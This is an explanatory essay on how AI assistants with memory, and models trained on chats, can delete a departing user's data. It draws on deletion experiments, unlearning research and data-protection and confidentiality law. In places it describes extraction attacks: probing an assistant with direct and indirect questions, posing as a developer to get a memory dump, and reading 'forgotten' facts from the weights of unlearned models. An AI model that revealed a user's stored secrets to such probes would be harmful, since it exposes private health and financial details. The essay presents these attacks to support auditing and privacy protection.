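- E2: an email in June confirming a follow-up with Dr Shah
- E3: a saved hospital web page that lists Dr Shah under its epilepsy clinic
- E4: a saved news article about Dr Shah's work at that clinic

Someone can infer the condition from any record that links Maya to Dr Shah together with any record that links Dr Shah to the clinic. The four sufficient sets are therefore {E1, E3}, {E1, E4}, {E2, E3} and {E2, E4}. If the provider deletes D, E1 and E3, the last set remains, so someone can still infer the condition. Deleting D, E1 and E2 also removes three records, but it breaks all four sets because nothing connects Maya to Dr Shah any more.

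Deleting D, E3 and E4 would also formally satisfy the condition, but anyone who saw the two appointments could still look up Dr Shah on the hospital's public web page. The provider should instead delete the link that exists only in its own records. This problem doesn't arise in the experiment, because Zhang and colleagues invented all the people and firms in it.

A provider also can't be sure it has found every sufficient set. Perhaps Maya once asked how long people must stop driving after a seizure, and the agent later noted that she had given up her car. Those two records form a fifth set, and deleting both appointments doesn't break it. Zhang and colleagues knew the sets in their test because they wrote the evidence themselves, but nobody has a list of the sets in a real person's 6,000 turns.

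### What was left after ten more deletions

Zhang and colleagues designed 456 secrets and hid them in fifteen invented conversation histories. The histories averaged 2,893 turns, about half as many as Maya's, and covered one to three months of work, family and social life. A typical secret had eight evidence turns spread over eight sessions, and these turns formed about sixteen sufficient sets. Breaking all of a secret's sets took three deletions on average and never more than five.

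They measured success in two ways. Native recovery is how often the assistant can answer a question about the secret using its own memory search. Residual recovery is how often the same model can answer when given every surviving record that came from the disclosure or the evidence. Each question had four possible answers, and the model could decline to answer. A response counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer with the options in two different orders, so lucky guesses rarely counted. With no memory to read, the model never answered a question correctly.

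The two measures can differ because an assistant's search may miss the relevant records. The records then seem to be gone, but a differently worded question or a better search program might still find them.

The experiment tested five memory designs, each with four language models (versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and MiMo). Two designs store conversations word for word, one retrieving single turns and the other whole sessions. MemoryBank adds daily summaries to the original turns, Nemori rewrites conversations as short narratives by topic, and LightMem keeps merged summaries without the original text.

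Zhang and colleagues first deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it. They then used each system's own search to find twenty more turns related to the user's request, and had a language model pick ten of them to delete. The table shows the percentage of secrets the models could still recover, as a range across the four models.

| Memory design | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more turns deleted | Residual, ten more turns deleted |
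|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word, single turns | 57–60 | 96–99 | 8–11 | 41–46 |
| Word for word, whole sessions | 17–29 | 97–99 | 4–11 | 54–64 |
| MemoryBank | 40–44 | 93–99 | 13–17 | 72–76 |
| Nemori | 53–65 | 85–94 | 25–33 | 52–57 |
| LightMem | 63–77 | 89–94 | 20–23 | 39–43 |

After the ten extra deletions, residual recovery was still between 39% and 76%, even though five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to remove any one secret. In the design that retrieves single turns, testing the deletion only by questioning the assistant would have missed about four-fifths of the secrets still recoverable.

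The main problem was that the search's twenty candidates contained only about half of a secret's evidence turns. The search tends to return records worded like the request, and a request to forget Maya's epilepsy isn't worded much like a calendar entry for Dr Shah. In a smaller run with 144 secrets and three of the designs, deleting all twenty candidates still left 43% to 72% of the secrets recoverable. Choosing ten turns from sixty candidates instead of twenty lowered residual recovery by 12 to 24 points.

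Residual recovery also depended on the kind of secret. Excluding the whole-session design, it averaged 72% after the extra deletions when someone had to follow a chain of people or firms, as in Maya's example. It averaged 24% when someone had to add up several values, because losing one payment makes the total wrong. The chains needed the fewest deletions, but their records were the hardest to find.

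The extra deletions also removed unrelated material. In the three designs with summaries, about six of the ten turns the language model chose to delete weren't evidence for the secret.

These results are probably worse than an ordinary deletion request would produce, because every secret in the test was given a trail of evidence, and nobody knows how many real secrets have one. Residual recovery also gives the model only the relevant records, which an intruder would have to find. That may not be hard, though, because a whole history averaged 116,000 tokens (pieces of words), which many current models can read at once. The deletion methods were deliberately simple, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that following names from one record to the next could find evidence that a search by wording misses. But the gap between native and residual recovery is too large to blame on the test's design,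 so an assistant that can't answer a question about Maya's health may still hold all the information needed to answer it.

### Tracing copies and destroying their keys

Copies are easier to deal with than evidence because a system can record where each memory came from, which is called the memory's lineage. If Maya's message about her condition went into a summary, and the summary went into a profile, the lineage connects all three.

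A delete function can leave copies on the disk even when every copy has been found. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested deletion in *Forget the Lineage* using mem0, an open-source memory program for agents. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, then used its delete function on every matching memory. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because mem0 writes the text of deleted memories to a history database.

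Cryptographic erasure deletes data without overwriting every copy. The system encrypts the data it stores and destroys the key to delete it, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Google Cloud was already using this method to delete customers' data.

The usual version gives each record its own key, which doesn't help with summaries, because the summary of a deleted message has a different key that still works. Ameur and colleagues connect the keys instead. Their system, Linera, works as follows:

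1. It keeps one small master secret, from which it computes a key for each incoming message.
2. When the agent writes a memory, the system computes that memory's key from the keys of all its "parents", the records it came from, plus a value of its own.
3. To forget a message, the system changes the master secret so that it can still compute every other message's key but not that one.
4. Without the message's key, nobody can compute the key of any memory derived from it, or of anything derived from that memory.

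The system can therefore make derived memories unreadable without finding them, as long as it identifies their parents when it writes them. The safest rule, which Ameur and colleagues call the sound rule, counts everything in the model's context at the time as a parent. A looser rule counts only the three records most similar to the new memory.

To test this, they planted 35 messages in 128 sessions of long conversations, such as one about a new door code and a building manager with an invented name. A small language model wrote the memories. They then deleted the planted messages and gave an imaginary attacker every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered something about each of the 35 secrets. With a separate key for each record, the attacker recovered 22, all from what the model had written. The looser rule left traces of three secrets, and the sound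 rule left none.

A larger model copied more, writing the exact secret into a derived memory 60 times in ten conversations with 71 planted secrets. The attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none after deletion under the sound rule.

Ameur and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions about encryption, that an attacker learns nothing from the derived memories when the system follows the sound rule, so the zeros aren't just luck. The proof doesn't cover the weights of a trained model or copies that left the system before the request. More importantly for Maya, it covers only what the system derived from the deleted message. Her appointments with Dr Shah came from her calendar and email, so they would stay readable after the system forgot her remark about epilepsy. Linera solves the problem of copies but not the one that Zhang and colleagues studied.

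### The cost in lost memories

The sound rule deletes many harmless memories, because it removes everything the agent wrote while the forgotten message was in view. If each memory draws on f messages and the user asks the agent to forget a random fraction p of all messages, a memory's chance of surviving is about (1 − p)^f. If p is 1%, that chance is 96% for a memory that draws on four messages and 16% for one that draws on 180.

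Ameur and colleagues found losses close to this prediction. When the agent summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of derived memories with the larger model and 74.8% with the smaller one. When the agent wrote memories from only four turns at a time, the loss was 3.8% or 3.9%.

Suppose Maya's condition came up in 60 (1%) of her 6,000 turns. If her agent had summarised whole sessions, forgetting those turns would destroy about 660 of her 900 memories. If it had summarised four turns at a time, forgetting them would destroy about 35. Both losses would probably be smaller in practice, because these estimates assume the turns are chosen at random, whereas people tend to discuss their health in clusters.

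Writing new memories from the surviving messages can restore most of what the agent loses. Ameur and colleagues scored the larger model's answers out of 100 by how well their wording matched the correct answers. With session summaries, the score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the model forgot 1% of messages, and returned to 27.9 after it rewrote the lost memories. With four-turn windows, the score started higher, at 31.8, and fell only to 30.7. Shorter windows look like the better design, but they also led the model to copy secrets word for word more often, which makes the lineage even more important.

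This drawback affects people who want their agent to forget one thing and keep working. Maya has left, so she doesn't mind how many memories the provider loses. The provider could encrypt each user's data under a single master secret and destroy Maya's when she leaves. It would first have to copy out the invoices and log entries it may keep, and encrypt them separately. Destroying the secret would make her old backups unreadable at once, rather than months later when the provider overwrites them. This works only if the provider has no spare copy of the secret, which Maya can't check.

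### A test that an auditor could run

An auditor could check a provider's deletion by opening test accounts and planting facts in them. Some should be unique strings, such as an invented door code, because these are easy to search for. Others should be ordinary facts with a trail of evidence, like Maya's epilepsy and Dr Shah. The auditor should also put a few facts in uploaded files and connected email, and use the accounts for several weeks so the system has time to write summaries.

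Before deleting anything, the auditor should check that the assistant can answer questions about every planted fact. Leaving some facts undeleted throughout also helps, because if the assistant stops answering questions about those too, its failure to answer questions about the deleted ones doesn't show that they were deleted. The auditor then asks the provider to delete particular facts from half the accounts, and closes the other half.

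In the accounts that stay open, testers should ask questions ranging from direct ones ("What is my door code?") to indirect ones ("What should I tell a new employer about driving?"). They should also pose as a developer and ask for a dump of the memory. Using only one type of question can give a misleading result. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini refused every request for a dump but revealed many of the same secrets when asked for them directly.

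Once an account is closed, the auditor can no longer question its agent. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* says people can reuse their email address after 30 days, so the auditor could sign up again and check whether any old data reappears. But an empty new account is weak evidence of deletion, because the old records might still exist without being connected to it.

The auditor therefore needs access to the provider's systems. Searching the live database isn't enough, because databases often leave deleted text in the file until something else overwrites it. Ameur and colleagues found all 35 of their secrets in this leftover text after ordinary deletion. They also compared each leftover embedding with the true sentence and 99 false ones, and picked out the true sentence for 26 of the 35 secrets. Guessing would have been right about one time in a hundred. After searching for exact text,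 the auditor should give the surviving records to a strong language model and ask it the planted questions to measure residual recovery.

The inspection should also cover login tokens, scheduled tasks and workspaces shared with other people. The provider's logs may not show whether a particular memory was deleted. On Claude's plans for organisations, for example, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off but not when a member edits an individual memory.

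To test backups, the auditor can ask the provider to restore an old copy on an isolated machine. The provider should then show that it deletes the planted facts again before anyone uses the data. The auditor should repeat the inspection after each waiting period the provider has announced, which for Google would mean at two months and again at six. Connected services need a separate check. The auditor owns the test accounts, so they can ask each service for a copy of the data it holds.

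A clean result is stronger evidence when the auditor has planted more facts. If the auditor recovers none of n independent facts, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). With 35 facts, the provider could still be failing to delete about one in twelve. The auditor would need 300 facts to bring that upper limit below 1%. They should spread the facts over many accounts, because one software fault could expose everything in a single account.

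A pass would be good evidence that the provider's normal process removes this kind of fact from the places the auditor inspected. It wouldn't cover notes that an employee had copied elsewhere or models trained on the chats. The test accounts should look ordinary, because the result wouldn't apply to real customers if the provider recognised the accounts and took more care with them. A failure is easier to interpret, since recovering one door code is enough to show that deletion didn't work.

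Maya can't inspect the provider's systems herself. After the deadline, she can send an access request and see whether the provider still finds anything about her. But if its original search missed the records about Dr Shah, a second search would probably miss them too.

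## Removing a user's influence from model weights

Deleting Maya's stored records doesn't change a model that her old provider has already trained on them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and nobody can look up which of them her conversations moved. Maya and her provider are invented, so any of these could be true:

- The provider trained an adapter for her alone, which the system loads only when it answers her.
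- The provider trained a model that all its customers share, using conversations from many people, including her.
- The shared model only read her messages and memories while it was answering her. Its weights never changed, so they contain nothing of hers to remove.

### Adapters and models that only read

An adapter is easy to delete if the provider has kept it separate. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) describes a system in which all users share a base model and four adapters for different subjects, none of which contains anything about a particular user. Each user also has a folder with a personal adapter of about 2–5 MB and some numbers that steer the shared parts. Deleting the folder removes the user's influence without retraining, though the provider also has to delete its backups.

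Deleting a user's own parameters removes that user's influence only if the shared components learned nothing from them. If a provider used the eight-number design by Sui and colleagues and trained the shared components on Maya's history, deleting her eight numbers would leave behind whatever those components had learned from her.

CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) says that a person can mistake a fact the system looked up in their data for one the model memorised. Maya can't tell from the chat window which one she is seeing, but the provider can check by running the model without access to her records and asking it the same question.

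### Which assistants train on conversations

Most of the big assistants are trained on personal users' conversations by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Jennifer King at Stanford, found that all six American developers it examined did this, and that some offered no way to opt out. Anthropic had just joined them by changing its terms for Claude, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (August 2026) reported that some services ask permission first and some offer temporary chats that they don't use for training.

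Opting out generally affects only later training. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* says Microsoft Copilot's setting covers future conversations. According to Bryme's unofficial guide, *Three settings, three different meanings of “no”*, OpenAI doesn't retrieve chats from completed training runs. Anthropic can't remove old chats from Claude models it has already trained, according to another unofficial guide by keyboardmonkey. Work accounts are usually safer, since Microsoft doesn't train its foundation models on their data and Anthropic's business contracts exclude training by default.

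A user who leaves can therefore keep old chats out of future models by opting out and deleting them, but no setting changes a model that has already been trained. Suppose Maya never opted out and her provider trained its shared model on all 6,000 of her turns.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The obvious way to remove Maya's influence is to retrain the model without her data. Unlearning is any procedure that aims for the same result, usually with less computation. Let D be all the training data, S Maya's part of it, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. *FIT to Forget* (2026) defines exact unlearning as requiring the unlearned model U(A(D), D, S) to have the same probability distribution as A(D \ S), the model retrained without her data. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different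 weights.

Approximate unlearning allows some difference. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses a formal version called (ε, δ)-unlearning, which requires that, for every set R of possible models,

P[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ are stricter, and if both are zero the unlearning is exact. For example, suppose 1% of retrained models would complete "Maya can pay at most £" with 1,650 by luck. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.0001, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models may do so.

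A model can meet this standard and still answer some questions about Maya correctly. A model retrained without her data might predict from other people's chats that someone with her condition wants a short commute. Unlearning doesn't have to remove that prediction, because it doesn't depend on her data.

Few providers could show that they meet the formal condition. Approximate methods dominate for large models, according to the survey *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, and most give up formal guarantees to work at that scale.

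### The arithmetic of sharded training

Sharded training reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning, but the provider has to set it up before training. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed it in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The provider splits the training data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. To remove someone's influence, it retrains only the models trained on that person's data.

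With 20 equal shards and all of Maya's data in one of them, the provider has to retrain one model out of 20, or about 5% of the system. It can retrain even less by keeping copies of each model from partway through training. Suppose it trains on each shard once, in ten slices, and saves a copy before each slice. If Maya's data is all in one slice, the provider restarts from the copy saved just before it and repeats, on average, 5.5 of the ten slices, or 2.75% of the original training.

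The saving shrinks quickly if her data is spread out. If it is in k shards, the provider has to retrain k/20 of the system, so four shards means 20%. If the provider scattered m of her records at random, it should expect to retrain a fraction

1 − (19/20)^m

of the system. Ten records would reach about eight shards on average. The 60 turns in which Maya might have mentioned her health would reach about 19, and all 6,000 turns would almost certainly reach all 20. The provider should therefore assign whole users to shards, and do so before training.

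Even then, a large provider gains less than one would expect from the 5% figure. If 100 users leave in a month and each has data in one random shard, their departures affect 19.9 of the 20 shards on average, so the provider might as well retrain everything on a schedule. Each model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it worse, and the provider has to run 20 models to answer one question. Sharding looks more practical for adapters on top of a common base model, provided the base model wasn't trained on users' chats.

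### Whether unlearning removes information or hides it

The most relevant recent experiment, reported in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tested unlearning on the kind of facts a former user would worry about. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until both could repeat every fact. They then used five unlearning methods to remove selected facts, and tried to recover those facts with full access to the weights.

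One of these methods is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the correct answer less likely. A common variant adds a penalty for changing the model's other answers. After this treatment, a model asked for a "forgotten" postcode produced nonsense, and by the usual measure it had forgotten everything. But the method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the model's ranking, where anyone who knew the method could find them. Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so for each position the researchers looked only at letters or only at digits and picked the one the model ranked least likely. This recovered about 97% of the postcode information.

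Another method trains the model to refuse with replies such as "I don't know". Here the researchers picked the most likely answer among those with a valid format. The table shows the average error, from 0% for perfect answers to 100% for completely wrong ones.

| Fact | Error when asked normally | Error when limited to valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
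| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

The fifth method, negative preference optimisation, resisted these simple attacks better, though the model had also forgotten less to begin with. A wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing. Hu and colleagues also trained a model without the selected facts, and its answers stayed near chance however they prompted it. This is strong evidence that the information they recovered from the other models was left over from training.

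These conditions made recovery easier. The models had memorised every fact word for word, whereas a large model might see Maya's rent limit only a few times among billions of sentences. The postcode test covered only five people. The attacker also needed the weights and the sentence around the missing fact, so a letting agency using an ordinary chat window couldn't do the same. But Maya's provider, which is telling her that her data is gone, does have the weights.

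Other work from 2026 mostly reaches similar conclusions. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and could restore much of the "forgotten" information after most of them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A method can stop a model from revealing a fact by changing only the last stage, which turns internal signals into words, while the earlier stages may still carry the fact. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content after further training on harmless data, so a provider's next routine update might restore some of what was removed.

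By contrast, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that one family of methods removed information from the internal features of image models as well as from their answers. In the same paper, a model retrained without one category of images never chose that category, yet a simple classifier reading its internal features could still recognise those images about 97% of the time. The model had presumably learned general visual features from its earlier training on other pictures. Finding information inside an unlearned model therefore proves little unless a retrained model lacks it. The postcode experiment passes this check, which makes it more convincing than most.

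For now, a provider that has used approximate unlearning can fairly tell a former user that it has made their data harder to extract from the model, but it shouldn't claim to have deleted the data.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Maya's right to erasure reaches the shared model only if the model contains her personal data. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data do. The answer in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is that regulators have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could:

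1. extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or
2. obtain such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, and regulators have to consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An output filter helps only with the second condition, which covers queries. The model that produced nonsense when asked for postcodes might meet that condition, but it would fail the first if an attacker could realistically get the weights.

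Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about someone in the training data. The EDPB gives the example of a model tuned to mimic a person's voice. An adapter built to reproduce Maya's preferences seems similar. For other models, the provider has to document its tests, but resisting known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others.

The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, even one trained unlawfully, though a regulator can still penalise the training. If the model isn't anonymous, people keep their rights over it, but CNIL accepts that the cost of a remedy can justify refusing some requests. If a public figure objects to a large language model retaining information about their job, CNIL would usually let the developer refuse to retrain it. But if an insurance model reveals how much a claimant received, CNIL says the company should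 offer a solution. Maya's rent limit is more like the claimant's payment than the public figure's job.

CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and allows providers to handle several requests in one periodic retraining. If they can't retrain within the legal deadline, they can filter the model's outputs in the meantime. CNIL prefers general filters that block personal data over a list of people who have objected, since a list can help an attacker work out who is on it. Providers may also ask people for the prompts that reveal their data. Maya could supply sentences from her export, such as the start of the message about her rent. Neither document binds the UK's regulator, though a provider with customers in both places might well follow them for everyone.

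### Orders to delete whole models

American regulators have sometimes gone further and made companies destroy models. The FTC first did this in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived even partly from Facebook users' data, according to the law firm Mintz. The 2021 case against the photo app Everalbum is the most like Maya's. Everalbum had allegedly promised to delete people's content when they deactivated their accounts, then kept it indefinitely. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* explains that the settlement required Everalbum to delete the content and any models it had developed with improperly obtained content. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

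Later orders covered Rite Aid's facial recognition, X-Mode's location data and Avast's browsing data (Locke Lord, 2024). The FTC may now be moving away from this remedy. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 without telling the users. OkCupid paid no fine. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the announcement that people see deleting data and algorithms as "more extreme measures".

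The FTC used these orders against companies that had allegedly deceived people or taken their data improperly, usually on a large scale. The orders don't give individuals a right to removal. Maya's departure alone wouldn't justify destroying a model that millions of other people use if her provider had told her plainly that it trained on chats. If it promised to delete her chats and then trained on them, she would have a complaint much like the one against Everalbum.

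### Whether a tiny influence has to be removed

Suppose the provider tests the shared model and finds nothing about Maya. Her conversations still changed its weights slightly, and she might want that change undone.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) suggest that the law doesn't require removing all of a user's influence. To test whether a result relates to a person, the guidelines propose producing it with and without that person's records and comparing what someone could infer about the person each time. If the inference works equally well both times, it came from the population at large. For example, a model might predict that Maya would pay more to live near work because most commuters would. If it predicts exactly £1,650 only when her chats are in the training data, it contains something about her.

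This is the same comparison as in the definition of unlearning, but the test is less strict. Exact unlearning requires the whole model to match a retrained one, whereas the draft requires only that inferences about Maya match. A difference in the weights would pass if it revealed nothing about her. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may change.

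Maya could object that nobody can be sure the influence reveals nothing. A provider can test only for attacks it knows about, and a better one may appear next year. Showing that a person's data was in the training set can also be revealing. This would matter little for a general assistant with a billion users, but if an agent serves only people with epilepsy, it would suggest that the person has epilepsy. These are good reasons to keep testing old models and to retire them eventually, but weaker reasons to retrain a model every time someone leaves.

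She could also argue that the provider is still profiting from her conversations. Her own contribution may be worth almost nothing, but the provider could say the same to every user, and their contributions together are worth a great deal. This is a fair argument for paying users or asking their permission before training, but it doesn't show that removal is the right remedy after they have agreed. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, and people generally accept that a human assistant who changes jobs keeps the general skills they learned.

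Removal also has a privacy drawback. Gradient ascent and similar methods require the data they are supposed to remove, so a provider that wanted to remove Maya's influence later would have to keep her transcripts until then. She is probably better off if the provider deletes them now and leaves them out of the next model.

On balance, a provider doesn't owe a former user the removal of an influence that reveals nothing about them, as long as it had permission or another lawful basis for the training. The provider should have to support the claim that the influence reveals nothing with tests, including some that use the weights directly. If it took the data without a lawful basis, it should at least retrain without the data at the next opportunity, whatever the model reveals, because it shouldn't keep a benefit it had no right to. If the start of Maya's old message makes the model produce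 £1,650, her influence isn't tiny, and the provider should block that output immediately and retrain without her chats.

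## Keeping learned preferences confidential

Maya is invented, but many real providers will end up in the same position as her old one. After an honest attempt at erasure, it still holds the log for the deposit dispute, some backups and perhaps a shared model that learned something from her chats. Her £1,650 rent limit could be in any of them. Data protection law restricts what the provider may do with the remaining data. So does the much older law of confidence, which can apply even without a contract or a fiduciary relationship.

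### What counts as a breach of confidence

The standard English test comes from a dispute about a moped. In 1967 Marco Coco spent about three months giving the manufacturer A.N. Clark drawings and advice for an engine he had designed, expecting the company to build his moped. They never signed a contract. Clark ended the talks and brought out its own moped, with a piston Coco had designed. The judge, Megarry (1968), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, said that someone suing without a contract normally has to show three things:

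1. The information is confidential in nature, which rules out anything already public.
2. The recipient got it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence.
3. The recipient used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who shared it.

The second condition is met if a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised that the other person was speaking in confidence. Britain's highest courts have since endorsed the whole test, according to *Information Matters*, a guide by the law firm Farrer & Co.

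Maya's rent limit seems to pass the test. She told her agent the figure but didn't tell anyone she was bargaining with. A company that invites people to tell a personal assistant what they can afford would struggle to argue that it didn't realise they were speaking in confidence. If the letting agency's agent used the figure to negotiate a higher rent, the extra rent would be her loss. Megarry left open whether a claimant always needs to show a loss, but he doubted that courts should protect "trivial tittle-tattle".

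Her health condition has extra protection in England. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004), the model Naomi Campbell sued a newspaper for reporting her treatment for drug addiction. Since then, people have been able to sue over the misuse of private information if they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, without having to show that they confided in anyone.

### Staying silent and not using

A provider could commit a breach of confidence without telling anyone Maya's limit, because the third condition concerns use. Coco's complaint was also about use. Clark hadn't published his design but was selling about 200 mopeds a week.

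A duty not to use information is harder to obey than a duty not to repeat it. Megarry considered a company that learns in confidence that a part should be made of aluminium instead of steel. The company might have worked this out itself in a week or a year, but it can't forget what it was told, and he was puzzled about how an honest company should proceed. He concluded that in business there was probably a duty not to use the information without paying for it. He refused to stop Clark's production before trial.

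This would be a poor result for Maya. If the provider only had to pay for using her limit, it might owe her no more than the extra rent, and the letting agency's business could easily be worth more than that. But Megarry allowed that the duty might be stricter outside industry and commerce, and a person's private finances seem further from commerce than an engine does. His puzzle is also much less of a problem for software, because a provider can run its agent without access to Maya's records instead of relying on it to ignore what it has read.

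Courts sometimes ban the use of confidential information for a limited time. Farrer & Co describe a case in which the food company Bakkavor used Kerry's confidential recipes. The court barred Bakkavor from using the secret details for about nine months, roughly the time it had saved by using them.

### What survives the end of an agency

American agency law has a similar rule that doesn't require proof of loss. Under § 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must not use or communicate the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. Maya could rely on this rule only if a court accepted that her provider was legally her agent.

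Section 8.04 forbids an agent to compete with the principal or help the principal's competitors, but only "throughout the duration" of the relationship. Section 8.05 has no such limit, so a former agent can work for a competitor the day after the relationship ends but can't bring the old principal's secrets along. The official comments to § 8.05 confirm that the duty continues after the agency ends, whether the agent kept a document or only remembers the information. The more lenient 1958 version of the Restatement let former agents use customers' names they remembered, though not written lists of them.

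The principal can consent to a use that would otherwise be a breach. But under § 8.06 the agent must disclose the facts that matter and deal fairly, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect. Maya wouldn't learn from a line in the terms of service about "improving our services" that her rent limit might help a letting agency, so accepting that line shouldn't count as consent.

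Some legislatures have applied the same idea to real estate agents, whose clients' secrets are much like Maya's. In Maine, a real estate agency's only duties to a client after their agreement ends are to account for the client's money and property and to keep the information the client provided confidential, according to the Maine Legislature's *§13281. Duration of the relationship*.

### Secrets and skills

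Maya's provider will say that its agents also get better with experience, and that it can't be expected to throw this away whenever a customer leaves. Employment law has dealt with the same argument for decades. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from vans and set up a rival business with several former colleagues. They knew the old company's customers, routes, delivery times and prices. In 1984 Mr Justice Goulding divided what employees learn into three classes:

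- trivial or public information, which anyone may use
- confidential information that becomes part of the employee's own skill and knowledge, which the employee must protect while employed but may use after leaving
- specific trade secrets, which the employee may never use for anyone else, even after learning them by heart

The sales information fell into the middle category. Brightmine's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler and others* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the result, so without a contract term restricting them, the former employees could use what they knew to win over customers. According to the case summary *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, one factor the appeal judges gave for recognising a protected secret is whether the information can easily be separated from what the employee is free to use.

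In *Lancashire Fires Ltd v S A Lyons and Co Ltd* (1996), the Court of Appeal accepted that the second class may often be very hard to tell from the third. *The Trade Secrets Regulations and Faccenda Class 2 Information*, on the legal blog Panopticon, suggests that a 2018 statutory definition of trade secrets may lead courts to reconsider the second class. It discusses a case in which staff took customer information from the travel company Trailfinders to a competitor. The competitor was liable too, because it ought to have known that the information was confidential. A letting agency that received Maya's limit from her old provider could be liable on the same basis.

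American law also separates trade secrets from general skill. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) defines a trade secret as business information valuable and secret enough to give an advantage over others, and a former employer can't claim a worker's general skill and experience as a trade secret. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list can remain a trade secret even if the former employee took it only in memory. Courts disagree about whether every employee is a fiduciary (DeMott 2015, *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace*). But even under the view that only some are, an ordinary employee who learns trade secrets owes the employer an implied duty of loyalty.

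### Three things Maya's agent learned

Maya's rent limit is a secret. It is a single fact about her that she shared for one purpose, and it is easy to separate from everything else the agent knows. Knowing it doesn't make anyone better at finding flats in general. It might not meet the American definition of a trade secret, since Maya wasn't running a business, but § 8.05 and the English law of confidence also protect personal information.

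A better method of searching listings is a skill. Suppose the agent learned while working for Maya that landlords who relist a flat after a fortnight usually accept a lower offer. The provider can teach this to all its agents, including the letting agency's, because it is about landlords. But if Maya worked for a property data company and had told the agent about her employer's unpublished method, that method would be the employer's secret, however general it sounded. A method can also reveal private information about the user, as "Search within ten minutes of the epilepsy clinic" does about Maya.

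Maya's way of phrasing emails is the difficult case. Suppose she apologises before she asks for anything and gives in if a landlord writes back twice. Everyone she has emailed has seen the apologies, so they are hardly confidential, and a court might well dismiss them as trivial. But no single landlord has seen the whole pattern. Megarry accepted that something built entirely from public parts can be confidential if the result is new. A profile of how Maya gives way under pressure would be new, and useful to a letting agency. The provider should therefore treat that profile as a secret, though it can keep the general lesson that short, polite emails get more replies.

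In all three examples, it helps to ask whether the lesson would still be useful to a stranger if it were written down without any information about Maya.

### Why a provider should get less freedom than an employee

Employment law is generous to departing employees because they have to earn a living and can't leave part of their memory behind. In *Printers and Finishers Limited v Holloway* (1965), the judge thought that an employer worried about what staff would remember after they left should ask them to sign restrictions on their later work, rather than ask courts to extend the law of confidence.

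Neither reason helps Maya's provider much. It can keep trading without the £1,650 figure, and it can usually find and delete the note that contains it. Her stored memories are more like the card index of customers in *Roger Bullivant Ltd v Ellis* (1987). The former employee could have contacted some of those customers from memory, but because he had taken the index, the Court of Appeal didn't try to separate the names he remembered from those he had looked up. However, it limited the ban to a year.

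The comparison with a human employee works better for model weights. If Maya's chats slightly changed a shared model, the provider may be unable to remove the effect, just as a person can't choose to forget. But the provider can still test the model and block outputs that reveal her secrets, which nobody can do with a former employee.

### Preferences Maya never stated

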